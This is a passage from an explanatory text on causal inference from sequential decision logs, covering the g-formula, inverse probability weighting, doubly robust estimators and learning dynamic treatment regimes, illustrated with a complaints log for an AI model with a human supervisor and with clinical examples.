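A complaint that escalates despite early help is probably hard, and one that stays calm without help is probably easy. Among both escalated and calm complaints, those that received early help are therefore harder on average. If hard complaints are resolved less often, early help will look harmful within each group, even though the coin toss gave it to hard and easy complaints equally often. Escalation is what statisticians call a "collider", a factor with two causes, in this case early help and difficulty. Selecting cases by the value of a collider makes its causes look related.

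Hernán and Robins show how large the resulting error can be with an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV. Treatment raises the CD4 count but has no effect on anyone's final health score. The severity of immune suppression, which is not recorded, affects both the count and the score. Patients treated at both times average 54.7 points and those never treated average 68.0, so treatment appears to lower the score by 13.3 points. Adjusting for the CD4 count still leaves an apparent loss of 8 points. Among patients with a high count, the averages are 76 for those treated at both times and 84 for those never treated, and among patients with a low count they are 44 and 52. Because the loss is the same in both groups, no weighted average of the two can give the true effect of zero.

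The adjustment method is at fault. The trial's records contain enough information to get the right answer, because the treatment decisions depended only on chance and the recorded count.

### The g-formula

Robins's solution uses the recorded state to correct for confounding of the later intervention, while letting the earlier intervention change how often each state occurs. For two decisions, the average outcome if every case received a0 and then a1 is

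E[Y^(a0,a1)] = Σ_l P(L = l | A0 = a0) × E[Y | A0 = a0, L = l, A1 = a1].

The sum runs over the states l, which here are escalated and calm. P(L = l | A0 = a0) is the share of complaints that reach state l after the early choice a0. The other factor is the resolution rate in the matching row of the log. This way of predicting an average outcome is called g-computation. The "g" stands for "generalised" treatment regimes, which include rules that respond to the state as well as fixed strategies.

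The formula follows from the three assumptions. Write L^(a0) for the state that a complaint would reach after the early choice a0. Splitting the average by this state gives

E[Y^(a0,a1)] = Σ_l P(L^(a0) = l) × E[Y^(a0,a1) | L^(a0) = l].

Both factors involve potential outcomes, so the next task is to replace them with quantities in the log:

1. The early choice was a coin toss, so complaints that received a0 are representative of all complaints. By exchangeability and consistency, the first factor equals P(L = l | A0 = a0).
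2. For the same reason, the second factor equals the average of Y^(a0,a1) among complaints that received a0 and reached state l.
3. Among those complaints, the supervisor's later choice was unrelated to the potential outcomes. The ones that actually received a1 can therefore represent the rest, and their potential outcome is the logged one.

Exchangeability has to hold at each decision, given the history up to that point, a condition textbooks call "sequential exchangeability". Positivity ensures that the log contains complaints with every combination the formula uses.

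For the strategy of never stepping in, the calculation is

0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.54.

The 0.6 is the escalation rate without early help. With early help alone, the escalation rate drops to 0.2, so the result is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.78. The table compares all four strategies with the two faulty methods. The method that holds escalation fixed uses the log's overall escalation rate of 40% throughout.

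| Strategy | Ignoring escalation | Holding escalation at 40% | G-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never step in | 0.736 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Early help only | 0.865 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Late help only | 0.650 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Help at both points | 0.775 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

With escalation held at 40%, the result for help at both points is 0.81, the same as for late help alone, so early help again seems to add nothing. The g-formula shows that early help adds 24 percentage points if the supervisor never returns and 14 if the supervisor always does.

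The 1,000 complaints without early help had a resolution rate of 68.8% in the log, compared with the 54% that the assistant would achieve alone. Late help accounts for the entire difference. It raised the resolution rate by 30 percentage points for 480 escalated complaints and by 5 points for 80 calm ones, which adds 148 resolutions. If a company withdrew the supervisor because its dashboard showed a 76.2% resolution rate, it would resolve 444 fewer of every 2,000 complaints than it expected.

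In the HIV trial, the g-formula gives 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60 without treatment and 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60 with it, which correctly shows no effect.

With more than two decisions, the formula has the same structure. If ā is the whole sequence of interventions and l̄ a whole history of states, then

E[Y^ā] = Σ_l̄ E[Y | Ā = ā, L̄ = l̄] × Π_k f(l_k | ā_(k−1), l̄_(k−1)).

The product includes the probability of each new state l_k, given the interventions and states before it. To evaluate a rule that involves chance or responds to the state, the analyst also multiplies by the probability that the rule would choose each intervention. Using the supervisor's actual probabilities gives 0.762, the average in the log.

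The result depends on what the log records as the state. If the company hadn't recorded escalation, the formula would reduce to E[Y | A0, A1] and give 0.736 for never stepping in. Parts of the formula can also be misleading even when the total is right. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a study of rubber workers in which people with sensitive eyes avoided jobs with formaldehyde and were also more likely to quit. This confounded the link between exposure and quitting, but the formula still gave the correct survival rate because eye sensitivity was unrelated to lung cancer.

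### Simulating cases forward

A process with 20 steps and two possible states at each has over a million possible histories, and most of them will never occur in the log. Analysts therefore use statistical models to estimate the probabilities, and simulate cases instead of adding up every history. This is the "parametric g-formula", and it works as follows:

1. Fit a model for each changing factor, given the history up to that point, and another for the outcome.
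2. Draw a large number of starting points from the real cases, and delete everything that happened later.
3. Set the first intervention to what the strategy requires, draw the next state at random from its model, set the next intervention, and continue to the end.
4. Predict each simulated case's outcome and average the predictions.
5. Repeat the simulation with interventions drawn from a model of what people actually did. This version is the "natural course", and it should resemble the log.

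With one decision, an analyst can keep every case's recorded features and change only the intervention. Morrison (2025), in *L12*, a University of Michigan lecture, explains that this fails with two decisions because the recorded state followed the first choice actually made. To evaluate a different first choice, the analyst has to simulate the state that would have followed it.

The fifth step is a useful check, but many researchers skip it or do only part of it. Lu, Picciotto and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula*, reviewed 86 applications of the method and found that 63 (73%) reported some comparison between the natural course and the data, but only 25 (29%) did so for all variables at all times. They then fitted 20 different sets of models to the records of 9,288 car workers to study how exposure to metalworking fluid affected deaths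 from cardiovascular disease. In 17 of the 20 sets, the simulated deaths matched the real ones well, but some of these 17, including one of the worst sets overall, simulated other variables badly.

A perfect match on every average doesn't prove that the models are right. Suppose the company's outcome model leaves out late help and uses only the logged rates of 54% for escalated complaints and 91% for calm ones. Its natural course still has the correct escalation rates, amount of late help and resolution rate, overall and for each early choice. But if the company simulates never stepping in, it gets 0.688 instead of 0.54. The natural course repeats the supervisor's past behaviour, so it doesn't test what the models predict when that behaviour changes.

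### Bone marrow transplants

Graft-versus-host disease is a common complication of bone marrow transplants in which the donor's cells attack the patient's body. It can be fatal, but the same cells may also attack any remaining leukaemia, so patients with the complication relapse less often. Relapse also raises the risk of death. A drug that prevented the complication could therefore save some patients but cause others to relapse.

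Epidemiologists used the records of 137 leukaemia patients to estimate the effect of such a drug. Within five years of their transplants, 72 had developed the complication, 43 had relapsed and 80 had died. The researchers measured the effect as a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups.

| Method | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, no adjustment | 1.2 | 0.77–2.0 |
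| Regression, adjusted for baseline factors | 1.2 | 0.71–1.9 |
| Regression, also adjusted for relapse and platelet recovery | 2.3 | 1.4–3.9 |
| Parametric g-formula | 1.1 | 0.91–1.3 |

For the last row, they simulated 137,000 patients day by day, once under the natural course and once without the complication. Preventing the complication hardly reduced deaths, partly because the share of simulated patients who relapsed rose from 33% to 42%. The fully adjusted regression holds relapse fixed, so it leaves out this harm and makes the drug look much more valuable.

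However, part of the difference between 2.3 and 1.1 arises because the methods make different comparisons. The regressions compare patients who have the complication with patients who don't, while the g-formula compares the whole group as it was with the same group if nobody had the complication. Only about half of the patients developed it, so the second ratio would be closer to 1 even if both methods were free of bias. With 137 patients, the estimates are also imprecise. The example shows that the choice of method can change a decision, but not which estimate is closer to the truth, because nobody ran a trial of the drug.

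### Errors that add up

Each simulated state is an input to the next step, so an early error affects everything after it. If the company's model estimated the escalation rate after early help at 30% instead of 20%, the estimate for early help alone would fall from 0.78 to 0.72, even with a perfect outcome model. Longer processes give errors more chances to occur. If a simulated conversation had a 2% chance of becoming unrealistic at each turn, about a third of conversations would have become unrealistic within 20 turns.

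A subtler problem is the *g-null paradox*. With common types of model, an analyst using the parametric g-formula can find an effect when there is none, however much data they have. Robins and Wasserman (1997) discuss the problem and propose alternatives in *Estimation of Effects of Sequential Treatments by Reparameterizing Directed Acyclic Graphs*.

In the HIV trial, early treatment appears to lower the score by 8 points at any given CD4 count, because of the unrecorded immune suppression. It also raises the share of patients with a high count by 25 percentage points. Those patients score 32 points more than the others, so this adds 8 points and exactly cancels the apparent loss. The cancellation works because the trial has only two treatment levels and two states, so the analyst can estimate a separate average for every combination (a "saturated" model).

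Now suppose that treatment comes in many doses. Morrison uses a linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for the state, which turns the g-formula into

E[Y^(a0,a1)] = θ0 + θ2·a1 + θ3·a0 + θ1·σ(β0 + β1·a0),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the preference model. If the treatment has no effect, this has to be the same for every dose a0. But θ3 isn't zero, because of the false association, and β1 isn't zero, because treatment changes the state. A straight line and an S-shaped curve can't cancel at every dose, so the estimate must vary with the dose. More data makes this worse in one respect: as Richardson and Rotnitzky explain, the probability of wrongly rejecting "no effect" approaches 1 as the sample grows. A company with millions of logged conversations could therefore be very confident in an effect that its choice of models had produced.

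It is less clear how much this matters in practice. According to *Revisiting the g-null paradox* (2021), the models can be correct for a two-level treatment, but only if some of their coefficients happen to be exact functions of others. Morrison's summary of this research reports that the bias was negligible in some earlier studies, and that more flexible models reduced it in newer simulations but sometimes left a substantial amount. The newer work also found bias in some cases where the treatment did have an effect.

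An analyst who only wants to know whether the interventions had any effect can avoid modelling the states. Robins's g-null test uses the propensities instead. For the complaints log, it computes

U = Y × (A1 − π1(L)) + Y × (A0 − 0.5)

for each complaint, where π1(L) is the propensity of late help, 0.8 or 0.2. If neither intervention affects any outcome, U averages zero, because the supervisor's choices are then unrelated to Y once the state is known. In the log, the values of U add up to 122, about five standard errors above zero, so the test clearly detects an effect. It doesn't estimate how well the assistant would do alone.

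### What a developer would have to model

A reward model can supply one part of the g-formula, an estimate of how good a case's ending is given everything that led up to it. The developer also needs a model of how likely each next state is after each possible intervention. In the complaints example, that model consists of two escalation rates. In a real conversation, the state includes whatever the supervisor reacted to, such as the customer's wording and earlier messages, and the developer has to simulate how customers would reply if nobody stepped in.

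The simulator has to produce the full range of replies in the right proportions. The most likely state is escalated without early help and calm with it. If no late help is given, a simulator that always chose the most likely state would predict a resolution rate of 30% without early help and 90% with it, so early help would seem to add 60 percentage points instead of 24.

The log must also record the state before each decision, including decisions not to intervene. A log with only the final transcript and a satisfaction score doesn't contain the escalation rates that the formula uses.

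The 54% applies only to the assistant that produced the log. A newly trained assistant would write different replies, so more or fewer complaints might escalate. To predict its results, the developer has to treat the assistant's replies as interventions too, and model how customers respond to replies that the old assistant may rarely or never have written. Weighting the logged cases avoids simulating customers, but it requires an accurate model of when the supervisor stepped in.

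## What does inverse probability weighting do, and when do its weights break down?

The 440 complaints that got no help had a resolution rate of 73.6%, well above the 54% that the assistant would achieve alone. The rate was higher because only 27% of them had escalated, whereas 60% of all complaints would escalate if nobody helped early. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) corrects this mix by counting some of the 440 more than others. It requires the propensities of the supervisor's interventions, but not a model of how customers react.

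### Reweighting the complaints log

IPW counts each case in inverse proportion to the probability of the interventions it received. With two decisions, the weight is

W = 1/P(A0) × 1/P(A1 | A0, L),

where both probabilities refer to the choices the supervisor actually made. An escalated complaint without help had a 0.5 chance of getting no early help and then a 0.2 chance of getting no late help, so its weight is 1/0.1 = 10. For a calm complaint the chances are 0.5 and 0.8, and the weight is 2.5.

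| State | Complaints without help | Weight | Weighted complaints | Weighted resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 360 |
| Calm | 320 | 2.5 | 800 | 720 |
| **Total** | **440** | | **2,000** | **1,080** |

The weighted resolution rate is 1,080/2,000 = 0.54, the same as the g-formula gave.

Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, treat the weights as numbers of copies, so a patient with a weight of 4 appears four times in a "pseudopopulation". Applying the weights to all eight rows of the complaints log gives a pseudopopulation of 8,000, with 2,000 complaints for each of the four strategies. Without early help, 1,200 complaints escalate and 800 stay calm whether or not the supervisor comes back, so late help no longer depends on the state. Early help still cuts escalations from 1,200 to 400 per strategy.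 Unlike holding escalation fixed, IPW therefore removes the confounding of late help without hiding the benefit of early help.

With more decisions, the weight has one factor per step:

W = Π_k 1 / P(A_k | Ā_(k−1), L̄_k).

IPW and the g-formula always give the same number when every probability and average comes straight from the counts, even if the causal assumptions fail. Hernán and Robins point out that the two can differ once statistical models replace the counts, and that a large difference means at least one model is wrong. They recommend always computing both. Similar answers are weaker evidence that the models are right, since both can err in the same direction.

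### Marginal structural models and stabilised weights

With many decisions, most fixed strategies never occur in the log. A marginal structural model fills the gaps by assuming a simple relationship between the interventions and the average potential outcome, such as

E[Y^ā] = β0 + β1 × (number of interventions).

The analyst estimates it by regressing the outcome on the number of interventions, using the weights. The states enter only through the weights, so the regression doesn't hold escalation fixed. With the weights above, the best line for the complaints log is 0.565 + 0.17 × (number of interventions). It predicts a 56.5% resolution rate for never stepping in, slightly above the correct 54%, because a straight line can't represent a second intervention adding less than the first. But the model avoids the g-null paradox, because if the interventions have no effect, β1 = 0 is correct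 whatever shape the analyst chose.

Robins and colleagues also propose stabilised weights, which replace the 1 in each factor's numerator with the probability of the intervention given only the earlier interventions. Among complaints without early help, 44% got no late help, so the weight of an escalated complaint without help drops from 10 to 0.44/0.2 = 2.2, and that of a calm one from 2.5 to 0.55. The weights now vary around 1, and the estimates of a simplified model like the line above usually become more precise. Stabilising doesn't help an analyst who estimates each strategy separately, so the result for never stepping in is still 0.54, with the same uncertainty. Hernán and Robins note that stabilised weights are invalid for strategies that respond to the state.

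### Importance sampling is the same device

Reinforcement learning researchers face this problem when they want to evaluate a policy, meaning a rule that chooses each intervention from the history so far, with data collected under a different one. They call the task off-policy evaluation, and their standard tool is importance sampling. It weights each case by

ρ = Π_k π_e(A_k | history) / π_b(A_k | history),

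where π_e is the policy under evaluation and π_b the one that produced the log. If π_e never steps in, the numerator is 1 for cases without any intervention and 0 for all others, so ρ is the IPW weight. For a policy that helps only late and only with escalated complaints, the calculation uses 480 escalated complaints with late help and 320 calm ones without. Each counts 2.5 times, and the resolution rate is 72%. No complaint needs a weight of 10, because this policy is closer to what the supervisor did.

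When software made the logged choices, it can record their exact probabilities. When a person made them, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities, and a wrong estimate biases the result. Suppose the analyst assumes that the supervisor stepped in late on half of all complaints, whatever their state. Every complaint without help then gets the same weight, 4, so the weighted average is 73.6%, the same as the unweighted average.

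### When a few cases carry all the weight

Suppose a case has 20 steps and the supervisor has a 50% chance of intervening at each. The probability that a case has no interventions is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A log of a million cases would contain about one such case on average, with a weight of over a million, and there is a 39% chance that it would contain none. If the supervisor instead had a 5% chance of intervening at each step, 36% of cases would have no interventions. The difficulty therefore depends on both the number of steps and how much the policy being evaluated differs from the logged one.

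The usual measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

*Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effective sample size as roughly the number of cases, collected under the new policy, that would give an equally precise estimate. For the 440 complaints without help, it is 2,000²/14,000, or about 286.

Weights can be far more extreme in real logs. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates a learned policy for prescribing drugs against blood clots to stroke patients. The 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, far below the 10% minimum in a common rule of thumb. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14. Even a single decision can produce extreme weights if the logged policy rarely makes some choices. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) uses a log of over 12 million recommendations to predict clicks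 if the system chose among 80 items at random. The algorithm that made those recommendations favoured items with a good record. The effective sample size was 0.16% of the log, and one recommendation had a weight of 12,500. Texts written by language models are also prone to extreme weights because, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out, a text's weight is a product over its tokens.

The variance of the weights can also look much smaller in a log than it really is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates a programme in which counsellors decide each period whether to give a family an extra visit. The exact variance of the weights is 2.8 over 4 periods, 256 over 16 and 5.8 billion over 64. But when Rawat estimated it from 100,000 simulated cases, the estimate was lower for 64 periods than for 32, even though the true variance rises with the number of periods.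 Cases with enormous weights are so rare that the sample contained too few of them. A developer who checks the effective sample size of a long log can be falsely reassured for the same reason.

Modelling the process sometimes avoids the difficulty. In Rawat's simulation, families have only five possible states, so a model can learn from every visit to a state, whatever happened before or after it. With 500 cases of 64 periods, the model's typical error was about 3% of the true value, compared with 285% for importance sampling. But the model had the right structure, which a developer can't count on.

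In other settings the information is missing from the log. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves this for an agent in a corridor with two lanes that look identical. The final reward depends on the lane, and nobody knows which lane the agent enters if it goes straight on at the first step. The policy under evaluation always goes straight on. Under the logged policy, the agent often passes through gates that put it in a known lane, which erases all evidence of where it started. To be right 90% of the time, even the best estimator needs 43 logged cases when each has 4 steps and 143,982 when each has 24, although the logged policy chose every action with a probability of at least one sixth. Seven new cases under the policy being evaluated would be enough at any length. A supervisor who rescues a conversation can have the same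 effect as a gate, because the ending no longer depends on the assistant's earlier mistake.

### What the usual remedies give up

*Clipping* caps the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. The bias can bring back the confounding that the weights were meant to remove. If the company caps the weights at 5 and divides by their new total, the estimate for never stepping in rises from 54% to 64%. With a cap of 2.5, all the weights are equal and the estimate is again 73.6%. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) finds that over long horizons every weight hits the cap, and a standard check of whether weighting has made the groups comparable can then appear to succeed. In the stroke study, an estimate that used weights capped at 10 differed from a purely model-based one by 0.055, more than the 0.02 limit the researchers had set as acceptable.

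The bias also depends on what the analyst caps. Retrace and V-trace, two reinforcement learning algorithms, cap the ratio at each step rather than the whole product, so a high ratio at one step can't offset a low one at another. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proves that a safety test with a per-step cap of 1, the level in both algorithms, misses all of the extra cost that a new policy would add, however much data there is. If the test caps the product instead, the bias can't exceed the weight that the cap removes.

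*Self-normalising* means dividing the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. This keeps the estimate within the range of the logged outcomes and usually reduces its variance, but it introduces a bias that disappears only as the number of cases grows. Rawat illustrates this with twelve simulated logs of decisions about when to replace an engine. Each log covers four periods, and a coin toss determined the choice in each period. Only one log followed the policy under evaluation throughout, so its weight is 16. Plain importance sampling estimates the policy's value at 2.97, while the true value is 2.05. Self-normalising gives 2.22, which is the result of that one log. In a version with ten periods, 21 of 40 simulated data sets contained no case that followed the policy to the end, so the weights summed to zero and the estimate was undefined.

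*Per-decision weights* apply to processes with a reward at every step. They weight each reward only by the choices made up to that point, since later choices can't affect it. This introduces no bias and usually reduces the variance. These weights cut the typical error from 1.56 to 0.60 in the home-visiting simulation with 2,000 cases of 16 periods. They make no difference for a complaint or conversation with a single score at the end.

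### The doubly robust estimator

G-computation fails if the outcome model is wrong, and IPW fails if the propensities are wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines the two and needs only one of them to be right. For never stepping in, it averages the following quantity over all complaints:

b0 + w0 × (b1(L) − b0) + w0 × w1 × (Y − b1(L)).

Here b1(L) is the predicted resolution rate in state L without late help, and b0 is the average of b1(L) over the states that would occur without early help. The weight w0 is 2 for complaints without early help and 0 for the rest. For complaints without late help, the weight w1 is 5 if they escalated and 1.25 if they were calm. For complaints that received late help, w1 is 0.

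If the predictions are right, the errors Y − b1(L) average zero among the complaints left alone in each state, so their weights don't matter. The differences b1(L) − b0 also average zero, which leaves b0, the g-formula's answer. If the propensities are right, w0 and w1 each average 1 given the history. The terms with b0 and b1 then cancel, however bad the predictions are, leaving w0 × w1 × Y, the IPW estimate.

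The faulty outcome model from the previous section, which left out late help and led g-computation to 0.688, shows how the correction works. Among complaints left alone, its predictions are too high by 24 percentage points for escalated complaints and 1 point for calm ones. The weighted average of the errors is

(1,200 × (−0.24) + 800 × (−0.01)) / 2,000 = −0.148,

and 0.688 − 0.148 = 0.54. If the analyst also used the wrong weight of 4 for every complaint without help, the estimate would be 0.624. With more steps there are further ways to succeed: Hernán and Robins show that the estimator also works if the propensity models are right up to some step and the outcome models are right from then on.

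An estimator can be right on average and still be imprecise. Rawat tested this on 500 simulated families over 16 periods, with a maximum total reward of 16. With wrong propensities, per-decision weighting overestimated the total reward by 79 on average. The doubly robust estimator showed no clear bias, but its typical error was 6.4, compared with 0.76 when both models were right. With right propensities and a wrong outcome model, its typical error was 0.78.

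Neither model can correct for an unrecorded confounder, because both work from the same log. If the company hadn't recorded escalation, both models could describe the log perfectly, and the doubly robust estimate would still be 0.736, the same wrong answer g-computation gives without that record. Robins and colleagues note that no method can give an unbiased estimate in this situation without strong additional assumptions.

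### Evaluating a small shift instead

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that importance sampling over many steps works only for policies very close to the one that produced the log. Some researchers therefore ask what would happen if the people or systems in the log behaved slightly differently.

One approach multiplies the odds of an intervention by a fixed number. If the company halves the odds of late help, its probability drops from 80% to 67% for escalated complaints and from 20% to 11% for calm ones, and the overall resolution rate drops from 76.2% to 74.3%. The largest weight is 1.67, and the effective sample size is 1,862 out of 2,000. This approach doesn't need positivity, as *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) points out for treatments that vary over time. If the supervisor helped with every complaint of a certain kind, halving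 the odds would leave the probability of help at 100% for those complaints, so the analyst wouldn't need to know how they would have ended without help. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) extends the idea to several simultaneous interventions.

Lai and Wager (2026), in *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, go further and estimate only the rate at which the average outcome changes as the policy begins to shift. Without discounting of later outcomes, this rate is

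Θ = Σ_t E[H_t × Γ_t],

where Γ_t is the total outcome from step t onwards and H_t is the relative rate at which the shift changes the probability of the action taken. The rate of change of a product is a sum, so the formula adds one term per step instead of multiplying the ratios together. Under Lai and Wager's conditions, the variance of their doubly robust estimator grows at most with the cube of the number of steps. Doubling the length of a case multiplies that limit by eight, whereas the variance for a very different policy can grow exponentially.

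Suppose the company cancels a small, random share of the supervisor's interventions, both early and late. The formula gives −0.176, so cancelling 1% of them would lower the resolution rate by about 0.18 percentage points. This estimate still requires exchangeability at every step. An estimate for a shift that replaces one action with another also requires positivity.

The effect estimated for a small shift also may not hold for a large one. Extending the same rate to cancelling all help predicts a resolution rate of 58.6%, but the correct figure is 54%, because each type of help matters more when the other is missing and the rate at the starting point doesn't include that. A company that wanted to withdraw the supervisor could do so in stages, using the log from each stage to evaluate the next small step.

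## How can a rule for when to intervene be learned from logs?

G-computation and weighting estimate how well a given strategy would do. Often nobody knows in advance which strategy to evaluate, and the best one probably depends on how each case develops. A log can help find it if the three assumptions hold for every option considered.

### Rules that respond to each case

A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules, one for each decision, for choosing an intervention based on the history so far. Rawat gives the example of Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children. At the end of each semester, a counsellor answered six questions about how a family was functioning, and the total score determined how many home visits the family received the next semester. The team feared that too many visits would make families dependent, stigmatise them or lead them to drop out,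 so it didn't give every family the maximum.

The value of a regime d is E[Y^d], the average outcome if every case followed it, and the optimal regime is the one with the highest value.

In the complaints example, more interventions always resolve more complaints, so always intervening would be best if it were free. Suppose instead that each intervention costs the company a tenth of what a resolved complaint is worth. The value of a regime is then its resolution rate minus 0.10 times the average number of interventions per complaint. Because the late decision can depend on whether the complaint has escalated, there are eight possible regimes.

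| Late help | No early help | Early help |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Only for calm complaints | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Only for escalated complaints | 0.66 | **0.72** |
| Always | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The best regime is to help early and then step in again only if the complaint escalates. Its value is 0.72, compared with 0.68 for always stepping in, 0.67 for the supervisor's practice in the log, and 0.54 for never stepping in.

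Comparing every regime soon becomes impractical. With four decisions instead of two, and two possible states before each later decision, there would be 32,768 regimes.

### Backward induction

Backward induction finds the best regime without listing them all. It solves the last decision first, because nothing that happens later can affect that choice:

1. *Solve the late decision.* For an escalated complaint, stepping in is worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and staying out 0.30, so the supervisor should step in. For a calm complaint, stepping in is worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 and staying out 0.90, so the supervisor should stay out.
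2. *Carry the values back.* If the supervisor makes the better choice each time, an escalated complaint is worth 0.50 and a calm one 0.90.
3. *Solve the early decision.* Without early help, 60% of complaints escalate, so the average is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.66. With early help, it is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.72, so the supervisor should help.

For K decisions, write H_k for the history before decision k and A_k for the intervention. If Y is the final outcome after costs, the calculation is

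Q_K(h, a) = E[Y | H_K = h, A_K = a],

V_k(h) = max_a Q_k(h, a),

Q_k(h, a) = E[V_(k+1)(H_(k+1)) | H_k = h, A_k = a] for k < K.

Q_k is the expected outcome of choosing a now and making the best choices afterwards, and V_k is the value of the history with the best choices from now on. With four decisions, the analyst would need a choice for each of 85 possible histories.

The order matters because the benefit of an early intervention depends on what follows it. If nobody steps in later, early help adds 24 percentage points to the resolution rate. If an intervention cost 0.22 instead of 0.10, a company that judged early help by those 24 points would pay for it, even though the best regime would be to wait and step in only after an escalation.

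The late rule also applies to complaints that didn't get the recommended early help. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, prove that the same rules are best for a patient who arrives partway through treatment, provided the record contains everything relevant that influenced the patient's earlier treatment.

These values also affect what an assistant should learn from a reward model. Escalation lowers a complaint's value by 0.40 if the supervisor follows the best late rule, and by 0.60 if nobody steps in late. An assistant trained on the 0.40 figure would learn the right priorities for a company that keeps the supervisor, but not for one that lets the assistant work alone.

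### Q-learning

In the complaints log, an analyst can read every average from a table. Real histories are too varied for that, so Q-learning, named after the "quality" of an action, replaces each average in the backward calculation with a regression. The analyst first regresses the final outcome on the history and the last intervention. For each case, the analyst then predicts the outcome under the better last choice and uses this prediction as the outcome in a regression for the previous decision.

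The method is simple, but every regression has to be right. Suppose an analyst lets the effect of late help differ between escalated and calm complaints, but wrongly assumes that all complaints without late help have the same chance of resolution. Their average in the log is 81.4%. With late help, the rates are 60% for escalated complaints and 95% for calm ones, so late help seems harmful after an escalation and worth its cost otherwise, and the analyst would recommend it only for calm complaints. The error then affects the early decision. Escalated complaints appear to be worth 0.81 and calm ones 0.85, so early help no longer seems worth its cost. The resulting regime has a value of 0.52, the lowest in the table.

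Careful analysts can also get the regressions for earlier decisions wrong, because assuming the best later choice puts a bend in the relationship they have to fit. Suppose the benefit of a late treatment rises in a straight line with the severity of an illness. The value of the best late choice then follows one straight line until treatment becomes worthwhile, and changes slope there. Schulte and colleagues show that even if a linear model is correct for the last decision, the correct model for the decision before it can be highly nonlinear. More flexible regressions reduce this problem, but they can produce rules that doctors can't interpret and may be unwilling to follow.

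### A-learning and structural nested models

To decide whether to step in, the supervisor only needs to know how much difference it makes. Any Q-function for a yes-or-no intervention splits into two parts,

Q_k(h, a) = m_k(h) + a × C_k(h),

where m_k is the expected outcome without the intervention and C_k is the difference the intervention makes, called the contrast. The best rule is to intervene whenever C_k is positive. Advantage learning, or A-learning, therefore concentrates on modelling the contrast.

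A-learning looks for the contrast that, when subtracted from the outcomes of complaints that received the intervention, removes its effect. If late help adds 30 percentage points for escalated complaints, subtracting 0.30 from the average outcome of those that received it lowers that average from 0.60 to 0.30, the same as for those that didn't. Under exchangeability, what remains after subtracting the correct contrast is unrelated to the supervisor's choice among complaints with the same history. The analyst adjusts the contrast until this is true, using the propensities to account for who received help. A-learning therefore needs a correct model of the contrast and either correct propensities or a correct model of the outcome without the intervention. In the example above, an analyst with the same careless baseline but the right propensities would still find that late help adds 30 points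 for escalated complaints and 5 for calm ones, and would recommend the best regime.

A wrong contrast still leads to a wrong rule. If the analyst assumes that late help has the same effect on all complaints, A-learning estimates that effect at 15 points. This is more than the help costs, so the analyst would recommend always stepping in, a rule worth 0.68 instead of 0.72.

Structural nested mean models express the same idea in potential outcomes. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, trace the field to papers by Susan Murphy in 2003 and James Robins in 2004. Robins's models describe the effect of a "blip" of treatment, meaning one intervention compared with none at a single decision. In the original version, no treatment follows the blip. On that definition, early help adds 0.14 after its cost. Robins's 2004 version assumes that the best regime follows,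 which gives

γ_k(h, a) = E[Y^(past, a, best later choices) − Y^(past, 0, best later choices) | H_k = h, A_k = a].

Now early help adds only 0.06, because the supervisor can rescue some of the complaints that early help would have kept calm. Wang and Tom show that γ_k equals a × C_k, so the blip and the contrast contain the same information.

Murphy instead modelled regrets. A regret is the expected loss from making one choice that isn't the best and then choosing optimally afterwards. In the complaints example, the regret is 0.06 for withholding early help, 0.20 for leaving an escalated complaint alone and 0.05 for stepping in on a calm one. A regime's value is the best possible value minus the sum of its choices' average regrets. Never stepping in has a value of 0.72 − 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.54, as before.

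### Searching among candidate rules

Another approach is to choose a set of acceptable regimes, estimate the value of each and pick the one with the highest value. Doctors often want a simple threshold, such as "treat if the CD4 count is below 250", so the candidates are regimes with different thresholds. Inverse probability weighting or a doubly robust estimator can provide the value estimates. For the best complaints regime, weighting uses the 800 cases in which the supervisor happened to follow that regime. Each case gets a weight of 2.5, which gives a resolution rate of 84% and a value of 0.72 after costs.

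This approach avoids modelling how the benefit varies, but it can't find a good regime outside the set. To stabilise weighted estimates, Si, Stephens and Moodie (2025), in *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, propose giving cases that depart from the regime partial weight instead of none. This introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows. A doubly robust estimator makes better use of the log, but its outcome model should strictly be refitted for every candidate regime. Analysts often save time by using the Q-functions from Q-learning as an approximation.

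| Method | What has to be right | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The outcome model at every decision | An error in the baseline changes the rule |
| A-learning and optimal structural nested models | The contrast, plus the propensities or the baseline | The analyst misjudges who benefits |
| Weighted search | The propensities, and a good regime among the candidates | Too few cases follow each candidate |
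| Doubly robust search | The propensities or the outcome model, and a good regime among the candidates | The search becomes unreliable with many thresholds |

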